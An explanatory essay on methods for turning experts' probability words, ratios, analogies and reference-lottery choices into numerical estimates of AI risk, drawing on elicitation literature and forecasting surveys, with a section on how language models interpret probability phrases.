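# Getting numerical estimates of AI risk and capability from experts' comparisons and analogies

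## What it takes to turn a comparison into a number

Expert elicitation is a planned procedure for obtaining experts' judgments as numbers. Granger Morgan's *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* describes it as seeking carefully reasoned judgments about an uncertain quantity or process, often as probability distributions. Engineers, food-safety agencies and health economists use it when data are scarce. O'Hagan, Buck and colleagues, in *Uncertain Judgements* (2006), name the safety of nuclear installations and the risk of terrorist attacks as problems where expert knowledge is essentially the only good source of information. Morgan warns against treating elicitation as a cheap alternative to doing the science.

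Researchers have asked AI specialists, security experts and experienced forecasters how likely it is that AI will contribute to an epidemic, a large cyberattack or human extinction. Some readily give a percentage. Others hesitate to, but will say that one outcome is much more likely than another, that a danger resembles a known one, or that a model works like a junior colleague. An analyst can often convert such statements into numbers, but only by adding something the speaker didn't say.

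When the statement is about an event, the number is a subjective probability, which is one person's degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone whose probability of rain tomorrow is 0.3 would regard $30 as a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains. Two experts can hold different subjective probabilities for the same event without either making an arithmetic mistake. Anthony O'Hagan's *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019) dates theories of subjective probability back at least to Frank Ramsey in 1926.

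### One question, four kinds of answer

In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) asked 8 cybersecurity experts and 13 superforecasters (people selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments) a suitably exact question: what is the probability that at least one data-damaging worm causes $10 billion or more in economic damage in 2026? A worm is malicious software that spreads between computers by itself, and a data-damaging worm wipes, encrypts or corrupts data. Respondents gave one figure for a baseline with no further progress in AI, and another assuming that AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to write, in three months of full-time work, the powerful exploits such a worm needs.

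Four hypothetical respondents refuse to give a percentage for the AI scenario. One calls the attack "unlikely". Another judges it about as probable as rolling a six with a fair die. A third says it is three times as likely as in the baseline. The fourth thinks of NotPetya, a destructive 2017 worm, and expects something like it to happen again.

One reader may take "unlikely" to mean 5% and another 30%. Morgan's paper *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* treats describing uncertainty in words alone as inadequate. Asking for a number does not always remove the vagueness. O'Hagan had participants on a training course imagine a taxi journey to Heathrow airport. Some first gave a journey time they were 95% confident of staying under, and others first gave a time they were "almost sure" of staying under. The first answers averaged about 90 minutes in both groups.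 This was a single small sample, but the result fits O'Hagan's suspicion that people who hear "95%" simply think "very likely".

The die is a better comparison, because anyone can work out that a six has a probability of one in six, or about 17%. Most reference events are harder to put a number on. If the respondent had compared the worm with a major earthquake in California, the analyst would need to know how often such earthquakes happen over the same period, and to decide what to do if the respondent had that frequency wrong. A reference point can also bias the judgment towards itself. O'Hagan asked roughly 180 people for the probability that the 2011 census had counted more than 8 million Muslims in England and Wales, and for the probability that it had counted more than 2 million. Those asked about 8 million first gave higher probabilities, on average, to both questions.

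To turn "three times as likely" into a probability, you need a baseline. The median expert in Halstead and Righetti's survey put the attack at 41% in the AI scenario, 3.5 times the baseline, while the median superforecaster put it at 15%, three times the baseline. These figures imply baselines of about 12% and 5%. The two groups nearly agreed about the multiplier, but their probabilities differ by a factor of almost three, mostly because their baselines differ.

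A ratio can be converted into probabilities without a known baseline if the outcomes compared cover every possibility. If the respondent says that having no such attack is seven times as likely as having at least one, the probability of at least one is 1/8, or 12.5%, because those are the only two possibilities. If the outcomes leave some possibilities out, the ratio alone doesn't determine their probabilities. The same survey asked for baseline probabilities of different amounts of total worm damage in 2026, and the median expert gave 20% to damage between $100 million and $1 billion and 0.095% to damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. The ratio is about 210 to 1, but 2% and 0.0095% would have the same ratio. Listing every possibility can distort the estimates, however, because people tend to spread probability evenly over the categories they see. O'Hagan describes a 1978 experiment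 in which Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked why a car might fail to start. When they folded four of the seven categories into "all other problems", subjects gave higher probabilities to the three that remained.

The comparison with NotPetya comes with no rule for weighing similarity, so someone has to decide which differences matter, and by how much, before it can yield a probability. Halstead and Righetti count two data-damaging worms since 2009 that caused at least $1 billion in damage, WannaCry and NotPetya, and derive a rate of about 13% a year. The close match with the experts' 12% baseline means little, because the survey question used a threshold of $10 billion. Only NotPetya comes near that figure, and counting it alone halves the rate to roughly 6%. Both worms also used exploits that had leaked from the US National Security Agency in April 2017, so they could arguably be treated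 as one accident. Both defences and AI have improved since then.

### Scales and scores

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, or p / (1 − p). A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25, or 1 to 4. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so 20% becomes ln 0.25, about −1.39. Log-odds are zero at a probability of 50% and have no upper or lower limit. This makes them convenient for small probabilities, where very different beliefs lie close together on the percentage scale.

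| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 1 to 332 | −5.81 |
| 3% | 1 to 32 | −3.48 |
| 12% | 1 to 7.3 | −1.99 |
| 41% | 1 to 1.4 | −0.36 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 0.41 |

The top two rows come from a real disagreement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), domain experts put the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and superforecasters put it at about 0.3%. In Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), the institute's research director explains why this gap can look small or large. It is under three percentage points, but it is also a factor of ten, and any calculation that multiplies the probability by a cost will give results that differ by the same factor. A difference between 50% and 60% may matter less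 in such a calculation. Percentage points matter more when a policy aims to keep total risk below a fixed level, such as 5%.

The choice of scale also affects what "times as likely" means. The experts' move from 12% to 41% multiplies the probability by about 3.5 and the odds by about five. The two multipliers are nearly equal when both probabilities are very small, but at probabilities like these an analyst has to establish which one the expert meant.

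Halstead and Righetti put WannaCry's damage at roughly $1 billion and NotPetya's at roughly $10 billion, a difference of one order of magnitude, or a factor of ten.

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply. For example, about 20 of every 100 events given a 20% chance should occur. Experts often don't achieve this. O'Hagan cites studies in which people gave ranges they were 95% sure contained the true value, but as few as 65% of the ranges did. He adds that researchers may have picked quantities with surprising values, which would make people seem less well calibrated than they are.

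The Brier score measures a forecast's accuracy as the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. The RAND Forecasting Initiative ran a question about state-linked, AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure in G20 countries. The crowd's final forecast was 4% and no qualifying attack happened, so the score was 0.04² = 0.0016. Had one happened, the score would have been 0.96², or about 0.92. A single result like this is weak evidence of skill, because a forecast of 0.4% would have scored better by less than 0.002.

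### Probabilities and capability magnitudes

Calibration and the Brier score require an event that either happens or does not. The remark that a model works like a junior colleague is about the size of a capability, so no single event can settle whether it is right. Checking it requires a unit, such as the length of the tasks the model completes, or the money and labour people would need to get the same result.

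Halstead and Righetti borrow a scale of this type for attackers, which Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, published in 2024. Its lowest level is roughly one person with limited professional experience in information security, working for several days with up to $1,000. The middle level is ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million. The highest is 1,000 specialists with several years and up to $1 billion. On this scale, "as capable as a well-known criminal hacking group" means as capable as ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million. The comparison is still rough, because an AI system might match the group at writing exploits but fail at other parts of the operation.

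The survey's AI scenario is more precise, since it states a share of hackers, a task and a period of work, all of which a study could measure. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* similarly recommends asking medical experts about quantities they might observe directly. This recommendation rests partly on judgment, because the health researchers found that almost all the available methods had little empirical support.

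A capability estimate can then help determine the probability of an attack. In Halstead and Righetti's model, each class of attacker *i* has a probability of being able to launch a major worm within the year and a probability of being willing to. The product of the two is pᵢ, and the probability of at least one attack is 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ), or one minus the chance that no class attacks. Multiplying this by the damage gives the expected loss, so a 20% chance of a $10 billion attack is an expected loss of $2 billion. A test result changes only the probability of being able to attack, so a large increase in capability adds little risk if nobody is willing to use it. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, likewise call capability assessments an imperfect proxy for risk.

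Experts also seem to find it harder to agree on quantities than on probabilities. Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts how much AI with given benchmark scores would change each component of one attack scenario. The answers varied far more for quantities (the number of attackers, attempts per year, damage) than for probabilities of success. Some of this difference probably comes from the scales, because a probability cannot exceed 1, while an estimate of damage has no upper limit.

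### Why AI risk is a hard case

Elicitation works best when experts have seen many similar events and learn soon afterwards whether they were right. AI risk offers few such events and little feedback. Even two large worms in sixteen years is a rich record by comparison. On GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page, the summary of a 2026 report by Matthew van der Merwe describes a catastrophic attack on the US power grid as four orders of magnitude more disruptive than any grid cyberattack so far, so there is no close precedent to count. Suitable experts are also scarce. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) complained that too few people know both AI development and the fields where the harm would occur.

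The probabilities are often very small, and Karger says that forecasting researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts in that range. Experience is also slow to correct such forecasts. If 100 independent events of the same kind could have occurred, a forecaster who gave each a 0.3% chance would expect a 74% probability that none did, while one who gave each a 3% chance would expect about 5%. It takes a long record like this to tell which forecast is better, and no such record can exist for human extinction.

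Long horizons make matters worse. In another Forecasting Research Institute project, people worried about AI put the risk of a disaster by 2100 at 25% and sceptics put it at 0.1%. The researchers looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring the two groups together. The best of these would close about one percentage point of the gap, by the participants' own expectations. Ratios also depend on the horizon, so a claim such as "five times as likely" needs a date. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert's probability of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 is 1% if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly. For 2100 the figures are 2% and 10%, also a fivefold increase. For 2030 they are 0.08% and 1%, an increase of more than twelvefold.

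An estimate also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. The institute's question counted only events that kill over a tenth of humanity within five years. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a multi-round survey of 272 experts, used a far lower threshold. As MIT Sloan reports it, a harm was catastrophic if it could kill over a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or do intangible damage on a similar, civilisational scale. On that definition, and assuming business as usual, the experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes within five years. The two results are therefore estimates of different events, and the panels and procedures differed too. The survey's financial categories also left a gap between "severe" losses, which ended at $10 billion, and "catastrophic" ones, which began at $100 billion, so a computer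 worm that caused $50 billion in damage would have had no label.

It helps to word the question carefully. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts and 22 forecasters about a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, which fixes the event, the threshold and the year. But exact criteria can exclude what a forecaster had in mind. In its 2026 survey, the institute also asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's AI models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count as restricting an initial release because Anthropic had already released both models.

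## What numbers people attach to probability words

An analyst can turn an expert's "unlikely" into a number by asking people what probability the word means to them, or by showing people probabilities and asking which word they would use for each. An organisation can also fix the meanings in advance with an official list. The numbers depend partly on the method. Most of the evidence comes from intelligence analysts, statisticians and members of the public rather than from people who assess AI risk.

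### Asking what a word means

Sherman Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) describes a misunderstanding among senior US intelligence officials. In March 1951 the Board of National Estimates, on which Kent sat, agreed on a report that called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". A few days later a State Department official asked Kent what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65:35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, and their answers ranged from 20:80 to 80:20. They had all worked on and approved the same sentence, but their probabilities differed by as much as a factor of four, and their odds by as much as a factor of 16.

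Rakotondravony, Ding and Harrison (2022), in *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely?*, also credit Kent with surveying 23 intelligence officers, who assigned probabilities to expressions common in intelligence reports. The officers' numbers also varied, but 23 people are too few to show how much analysts in general disagree.

In a larger survey from the same period, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark asked 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers about 41 expressions. He counted a consensus when at least 70% of the answers fell within 10 percentage points of the most common one, and 16 expressions met that standard. The analysts' most common answer for "probably" was 75%, and 90% of them came within 10 points of it. For "unlikely" it was 20%, and 80% of them came that close. There was no consensus on "possibly", for which the most common answer was 50% but only 53%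 of analysts were within 10 points of it. "Serious possibility" still divided people, with most answers spread between 25% and 95%. Policy officers tended to give lower numbers than analysts, so a warning could sound milder to its readers than its writers intended. Wark ran the survey informally and could not rule out that colleagues had compared answers.

In 1990 Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz combined 20 studies of 52 probability expressions. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) summarises their main result, that different groups of people gave similar numbers for most expressions. "Possible" was an exception. Some respondents put it near zero and others near 50%, so the average of about 37% doesn't reflect either view.

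Willems, Albers and Smeets (2019), in *Variability in the interpretation of Dutch probability phrases*, tested whether people who work with statistics agree more than others. They asked 881 Dutch speakers to read 29 phrases in everyday sentences, such as one about a hotel that was likely to be fully booked, and mark a probability for each on a slider. Answers for most phrases covered 30 to 40 percentage points, but some covered more, such as those for "probable", which ran from 40% to 95%. People agreed more on words such as "never" and "certain", where answers covered about 15 points.

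The 226 participants who were statisticians, or who ran statistical analyses at least monthly, also disagreed widely among themselves. Their average answers never differed by more than four points from those of the other 655. Working with probabilities does not seem to teach people a common meaning for the words, so an AI researcher's technical training is no reason to trust a standard conversion from words to numbers. The study's comparison of experts with laypeople is limited, because Willems and colleagues recruited the laypeople through Twitter and 58% of them were highly educated.

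Group averages can agree closely even when individuals don't, because personal differences largely cancel out. The Dutch average of 75% for "likely" may be a fair translation for a large panel, but it could be far off for any one expert.

A single number also hides how vague the word is to the person using it. Kent took "possible" to cover everything from 10% to 90%. Wark's scoring rule would have recorded this range as 50%, the same as for someone who meant an even chance. Willems and colleagues suggest letting people give a lower and an upper bound. An analyst could then tell whether two experts disagree or just use the word loosely.

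### Asking which word fits a number

These surveys ask people what number a phrase means, but an expert who says "almost no chance" is choosing a phrase to express a belief. Rakotondravony and colleagues tested both directions with 250 people, 50 native speakers each of Arabic, English, French, German and Mandarin. Participants imagined drawing a tile at random from 100 and winning a prize if it was orange. In one task they saw a phrase and coloured the number of tiles that matched it. In the other they saw between 5 and 95 orange tiles and chose a phrase to describe the chance of winning.

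People tended to give a phrase more extreme numbers when they drew it than when they chose it to describe a picture. Asked to draw "almost no chance", they coloured very few tiles, but they also used the phrase for pictures with more. A conversion table built from the drawings would therefore tend to assign too low a number to an expert's "almost no chance". Part of the gap may come from the design, because nobody was shown a picture with fewer than five orange tiles. A participant who thought of "almost no chance" as 1% could not use it that way. Many AI-risk estimates are below 5%, where the description task provides no data.

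It was also hard to predict which phrase someone would pick. For 40 orange tiles, the Arabic speakers used 15 different phrases and the Mandarin speakers used seven. Translation is another problem for international panels. German speakers drew *möglich* about 26 points lower than English speakers drew "likely", its counterpart in the study. But *möglich* usually means "possible", so some of the differences between languages probably come from the study's choice of translations.

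### Fixing the meanings in advance

After the Yugoslavia episode, Kent and a colleague tried to draw up a standard list of probability phrases. They first attached odds to 11 phrases, but decided their evidence did not justify such fine distinctions. Their second attempt started from the numbers and had five levels: almost certain (93%), probable (75%), chances about even (50%), probably not (30%) and almost certainly not (7%), each give or take 5 to 12 percentage points. They reserved "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and ruled out phrases such as "serious possibility". The list treated "unlikely" as a synonym of "probably not", at about 30%, but Kent's note to readers put it at about 25%.

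Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", resisted. Their best argument was that many readers would miss the intended meaning no matter how carefully the writer chose the word. Kent admitted this was true and said he deplored it.

Official lists that give numerical ranges for probability words are now common. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes one from the US Director of National Intelligence, in which "even chance" means 45% to 55%. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66%. Readers often keep their everyday meanings even with the list in front of them. Lists based on the way readers already use the words work better.

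A list of probability phrases can help in an interview if the expert sees each phrase's numerical range while choosing, because the analyst then knows which range the expert picked. But as Friedman and colleagues point out, choosing a phrase from such a list already requires deciding roughly where the probability lies. The expert could therefore just as well state a number.

### How the event changes the word

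Thomas Wallsten and colleagues showed in 1986 that readers mix a probability word with their own idea of how common the event is. In an example Willems and colleagues take from them, someone who reads that rain is "likely" next June will probably think of a higher number for Manchester than for Barcelona. Even the deliberately neutral sentences in the Dutch survey changed the average number for a phrase by as much as 25 points.

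In experiments reviewed by Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, people also took the same phrase to mean a higher probability when the consequences were more severe. In one, they took "possible" to mean a higher probability for deafness than for insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common. A plausible explanation is that speakers soften bad news and listeners correct for it.

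For an AI catastrophe, these effects would oppose each other. A reader who thinks such events are very rare should attach a lower number to "unlikely", but the severity of the event should raise that number. None of these experiments shows which effect would be larger. Two readers could also agree with an expert's "unlikely" while having quite different probabilities in mind, because they started from different base rates.

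Another problem is that the average numbers people give for "likely" and "unlikely" don't add up to 100%. The Dutch participants' averages were 75% and 16%, and the averages in Mosteller and Youtz's synthesis add up to about 85%. Suppose one expert says that a safe outcome is likely and another says that a disaster is unlikely. Using the Dutch averages, an analyst would put the probability of disaster at 25% for the first expert and 16% for the second, although both may believe the same thing. People also translate negative phrases into numbers less precisely. Petridis and colleagues cite an experiment by Smithson and colleagues that found this and a larger replication by Wintle and colleagues.

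### How much is "much more probable"?

An expert may also say that AI makes an attack "much more probable" without saying how probable the attack is with or without AI. Elsaesser and Henrion (1989), in *How much more probable is "much more probable"?*, tested how large a change such phrases describe, because they wanted software to explain in words how new evidence had altered a probability. Nineteen technical staff at MITRE, a US research organisation, judged a total of 747 changes. In the sample question, new information had reduced an event's probability from 5% to 1%. For each decrease, participants completed a sentence with one of four phrases, from "a little less likely" to "a great deal less likely". For each increase, they chose from the matching phrases.

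Elsaesser and Henrion compared three rules for how phrases describe a change from an old probability p₁ to a new one p₂. Each phrase might stand for a constant ratio (p₂ = c·p₁), a constant difference (p₂ = p₁ + c), or a constant ratio between the old and new odds. If a phrase describes a rise from 10% to 20%, then for a starting probability of 40% it describes a rise to 80% with a constant ratio, 50% with a constant difference, and 60% with a constant odds ratio.

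The constant difference fitted best. "A little more likely" covered rises of up to about 9 percentage points, "somewhat more" 9 to 18, "quite a bit more" 18 to 32, and "a great deal more" anything larger. The results use "quite a bit" where the sample question uses "much", so "much more probable" apparently means a rise of roughly 18 to 32 points.

The fitted boundaries matched 72% of the participants' choices. Random guessing among four phrases would match about 25%, so the pattern is real. But Elsaesser and Henrion checked the boundaries against the same answers they had used to fit them, so the match would probably be lower for new participants. The boundary for "a great deal less likely" also broke the pattern. A probability starting at 80% had to fall 46 points, to about 34%, before that phrase became the best description, while one starting at 40% had to fall only 28 points, to about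 12%.

A constant difference makes little sense for small probabilities. Under the fitted boundaries, a fall from 5% to 1% would count as "a little less likely" because it is only four points, but a risk analyst would call it a fivefold reduction. Someone who says that a 0.3% risk of extinction has become "much more probable" after some discovery would not normally mean that it has risen above 18%. The experiment used only probabilities from 1% to 99%, and Elsaesser and Henrion warn that the pattern may be quite different outside that range.

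They also gave people numbers and asked for phrases, so the results do not show what number a listener imagines when they hear "much more probable". Some pairwise comparison scales attach a fixed ratio to each verbal label, but a constant ratio fitted these answers less well. Asking the expert for the old and new probabilities is safer.

### How much accuracy words lose

Even if everyone agreed on what the words meant, a short list of them would lose information. Friedman and colleagues measured the loss using 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015 on 380 questions about world politics. The forecasts came from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in a series of forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency.

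Friedman and colleagues rounded each forecast to the middle of the range it fell in, as if the forecaster had used a word for that range. With three equal ranges, for low, moderate and high confidence, a forecast of 70% becomes 83.3%. They then calculated how much the rounding worsened the Brier scores. The table gives the average increase across questions.

| Forecasters | Official US phrases (7) | 7 equal ranges | 3 equal ranges | 2 equal ranges |
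|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Most people's forecasts lose very little accuracy when they are rounded to seven phrases. The superforecasters' percentage losses look very large partly because their scores were so good to begin with. If an event does not happen, a forecast of 2% scores 0.0004. Rounding it to 7.1%, the middle of the lowest of seven equal ranges, raises the score to 0.0051, which is about 13 times worse but a tiny absolute difference. The superforecasters' median loss with seven equal ranges was about 10%, much less than the average.

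The calculation assumes that readers recover the exact middle of the intended range, so it leaves out misunderstanding. Readers who disagree as much as the Dutch participants did would lose more. But the forecasts looked only 76 days ahead on average, so the results may not carry over to AI questions about 2050 or 2100.

For forecasts below about 14%, rounding to seven equal ranges made the superforecasters' scores clearly worse but slightly improved the median result for forecasters as a whole, probably because many of them had been too confident. AI risk analysts have to use this part of the scale. The lowest phrase on the official US list, "remote", covers 1% to 5%. That includes the XPT experts' 3% probability of extinction but not the superforecasters' 0.3%. Stretching "remote" to cover both would hide a tenfold disagreement.

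### Do numbers give false precision?

Many intelligence analysts object that giving a number implies more knowledge than anyone has. Friedman and colleagues quote a textbook by Lowenthal, who asks how a 6-in-10 chance differs from a 7-in-10 chance, other than in greater conviction.

They rounded forecasts to ranges on the probability scale and looked for the smallest number of ranges that caused no statistically detectable loss of accuracy. For individual superforecasters this averaged 11.3, or ranges about 9 points wide, so the difference between 60% and 70% was generally informative but the difference between 63% and 64% probably was not. When they analysed each question separately, with all forecasters together, the average was 6.1, or ranges about 16 points wide. Lowenthal's doubt is therefore reasonable for some forecasters and questions, although the test also detects finer distinctions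 with more forecasts. Education and numeracy predicted little about how finely a person could usefully divide the scale, so disliking mathematics is not a good reason to excuse an expert from giving numbers.

Vague words can also do more damage than an overprecise number. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that Cuban exiles would topple Fidel Castro at about 30%. In their report to President Kennedy, they wrote that the plan had a "fair chance of success". The report's author expected people to understand this as "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable. Writing "about 30%" would not have overstated what the chiefs knew.

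An expert who worries about false precision can give a range or a round number. Ulmer and colleagues note that people usually understand round numbers as approximate, so "50%" sounds less exact than "52%". Listeners who are uncomfortable with numbers may still misread them. Willems and colleagues recommend replacing a probability phrase with a number or giving both.

### How language models read probability words

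An analyst might ask a language model to convert interview transcripts into numbers, or might read a risk assessment that a model has written. In both cases it matters whether the model uses probability words the way people do.

In August 2026 Petridis and colleagues published a study of 19 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They gave each model 11 phrases, asked for a number from 0 to 100, repeated every question ten times, and compared the answers with Mosteller and Youtz's averages. The models put the phrases in the same order as people did and came very close to the human figures for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They generally gave higher numbers than people for the other phrases. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% among models and 37% among people. A person who reads "unlikely"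 in a model's report may therefore imagine a lower probability than the model would give that word.

The upward shift was about two points larger for "unlikely" and "improbable" than for "likely" and "probable". Petridis and colleagues call this difference suggestive because it was borderline statistically significant and disappeared when they asked the models to explain their answers. Asking for explanations made most models more consistent across attempts but did not remove the upward shift itself. The experiment used only one wording for each task. The human averages are also more than 35 years old, so some of the gap could come from changes in how people use the words.

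Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model was consistent with itself. They gave it a number and asked for a matching word, then separately asked what number the word meant. On average, the second number differed from the first by 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 6.6 points for Claude Opus 4.5. Answering 50 every time would give an average error of 25 points. GPT-5.4 nano, Qwen-14B, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B all did worse than that, so the choice of model matters a great deal.

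These tests used words without any subject matter. Petridis and colleagues also describe a 2024 experiment by Belem and colleagues, in which models gave a phrase a higher number when it accompanied a statement they treated as true, an effect much larger than in people. If a model converts "unlikely" to a number in an expert's sentence about AI catastrophe, the number may partly reflect the model's own estimate of the risk. An analyst can reduce this problem by giving the model only the phrase, but then loses any evidence the context gives of what the expert meant.

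A model's hedging may not correspond to its accuracy at all. Ulmer and colleagues found that five commercial models' use of uncertainty phrases depended heavily on the subject and the conversation. Calibration errors reached 44%, and in some cases the models used more confident wording for answers that were less likely to be correct.

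## Comparing an AI risk with events of known probability

An expert who cannot choose between 2% and 5% for a risk may still be able to say whether it is more or less likely than rolling a six on a die. *Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023) notes that comparisons feel easier to make than numerical estimates, and that people's comparative judgments are often more stable than their absolute ones. A few comparisons with events of known probability are enough to produce a numerical estimate.

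### The reference lottery

In a reference lottery, the expert chooses between two imaginary tickets with the same prize. For example, one ticket might pay $1,000 if a computer worm causes at least $10 billion in damage in 2027, and the other $1,000 if someone draws a red ball from an urn of 100 balls. Both pay out on the same day in January 2028, so the expert has no reason to prefer one for paying sooner.

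The analyst starts with 50 red balls, and the expert chooses the urn ticket, so she must think the worm's probability is below 50%. With five red balls she chooses the worm ticket, so she must think it is above 5%. She chooses the urn ticket again with 20 red balls and the worm ticket with ten. With 15 she has no preference, so the analyst records her probability as 15% without her having to state a percentage.

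Let p be the probability she assigns to the worm, q the share of red balls, and v the value of the prize to her. The worm ticket is worth p·v to her and the urn ticket q·v, so they are equal when p = q. Her attitude to risk makes no difference, because both tickets pay either $1,000 or nothing.

### When the choice gives the wrong number

This calculation assumes that the expert values the prize equally whichever ticket wins it. She may not. Let the $1,000 be worth a to her if the worm strikes and b if it doesn't. The worm ticket pays only if the worm strikes, so it is worth p·a. The urn ticket can pay in either case, so it is worth q·[p·a + (1 − p)·b]. Setting these equal and rearranging gives

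q / (1 − q) = p / (1 − p) × a / b.

The analyst therefore records the expert's real odds multiplied by a/b. If the expert thinks the worm attack has a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4), but the money would be worth half as much to her if the attack happened, the analyst records odds of 1 to 8, or about 11%. An expert whose business would suffer from the attack might need the money more if it happened, which would push the estimate up.

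Human extinction is the extreme case. Nobody could collect the prize, so a is zero, and a rational expert would take the urn ticket even if only one ball in a million were red. The lottery would give a probability near zero whatever she believed. An analyst can avoid this by dropping the prize and asking which event is more likely. This removes the reward for answering carefully, but a bet about a distant date offers little incentive anyway. In Rodriguez and Harris's interview, Karger says it is very hard to make people care about winning $10 for an accurate forecast of 2100.

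The expert also has to understand the known chance. Fifteen red balls out of 100 are easy to picture, but natural comparisons can be confusing. A person's lifetime chance of dying from lightning is about 1 in 300,000. Spread evenly over 80 years, that is about 1 in 24 million per year. If the expert thinks of the yearly figure and the analyst uses the lifetime one, the estimate will be off by a factor of 80.

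Another difficulty is that many people prefer a bet with known chances to one with unknown chances, as Daniel Ellsberg argued in 1961. An expert with this preference might take the urn ticket because she knows how many balls are red, even if she thinks the worm is slightly more likely. The analyst can check for this by running a second lottery on the worm *not* happening. If she is indifferent at 15 red balls in the first lottery and at 75 in the second, her two probabilities add up to only 90%, which suggests that she is avoiding the bets with unknown chances.

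Real prizes do not guarantee honest answers either. Economists often use the binarized scoring rule to reward people for stating their beliefs, giving more accurate answers a better chance of winning a fixed prize. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson found in 2022 that this rule systematically distorted the beliefs people reported, according to *Replication* (2025), the registration of an experiment that repeated theirs.

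Lotteries can also fail in practice. Van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues tried them with two cancer specialists while building a model of oesophageal cancer that needed almost 3,000 probabilities (*How to Elicit Many Probabilities*, 2013). The lotteries took far too long, and the doctors often found them hard to imagine because they involved rare or unethical situations. Asking the doctors to picture 100 patients with the same characteristics worked no better, since the disease is uncommon in the Netherlands. Van der Gaag and colleagues eventually gave them a written description of each case and a scale marked with words and numbers, and the doctors then produced 150 to 200 rough estimates an hour.

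An AI risk study usually needs far fewer probabilities, so speed matters less. AI experts will probably have more trouble imagining the situation than the two doctors did, because the doctors had treated many cancer patients, while no AI expert has seen a catastrophe of the kind these surveys ask about.

### Finding the right order of magnitude

An urn of 100 balls cannot represent a probability below 1%. For smaller risks, the analyst can first find the order of magnitude, then narrow the range. Random codes make convenient reference events because the chance of guessing an n-digit code on the first try is exactly 1 in 10ⁿ.

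Suppose an expert thinks the probability of AI causing human extinction by 2100 could be anywhere from 1 in 100 million to 1, a range of eight orders of magnitude. Each question below halves the remaining range on a logarithmic scale.

| Is extinction more likely than guessing... | Chance of guessing | Expert's answer | Range that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| a four-digit code? | 1 in 10,000 | More likely | 1 in 10,000 to 1 |
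| a two-digit code? | 1 in 100 | Less likely | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 |
| a three-digit code? | 1 in 1,000 | More likely | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |

The expert's three answers have narrowed the range for her probability from eight orders of magnitude to one. She could next compare extinction with drawing the only red ball from an urn of 300 balls. If she thinks extinction is less likely, her probability is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 300.

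An analyst who needs a single number should normally take the geometric mean, which is the square root of the product of the two limits. After the third question this gives √(0.001 × 0.01), or about 0.32%, which is a factor of about 3.2 from each limit. The ordinary average, 0.55%, is much closer to the upper limit in relative terms.

Each answer rules out half the range, so later answers can't correct an early mistake. If the expert had wrongly answered "less likely" to the first question, her final estimate could not have been above 1 in 10,000. The starting point may also influence her, as in O'Hagan's census experiment, where people who first considered a higher figure gave higher probabilities. It would therefore be sensible to repeat the exercise from a different starting point and report a range if the results differ.

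Indifference is also harder to interpret for very small probabilities. An expert who cannot choose between the worm ticket and 15 red balls probably thinks the chances are about equal. But if she cannot say whether extinction is more likely than guessing a six-digit code in one try, she may only mean that both seem extremely unlikely. The analyst should therefore also ask about seven-digit and eight-digit codes. If the expert cannot choose in those cases either, her answers don't distinguish 1 in a million from 1 in 100 million.

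### The same public, two very different answers

The Forecasting Research Institute learned how much reference events can matter when it surveyed the public alongside its 2022 tournament, the XPT. It recruited 912 college graduates through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. According to a post Williams wrote with the institute, they were largely from the UK and the US and answered a subset of the tournament's questions.

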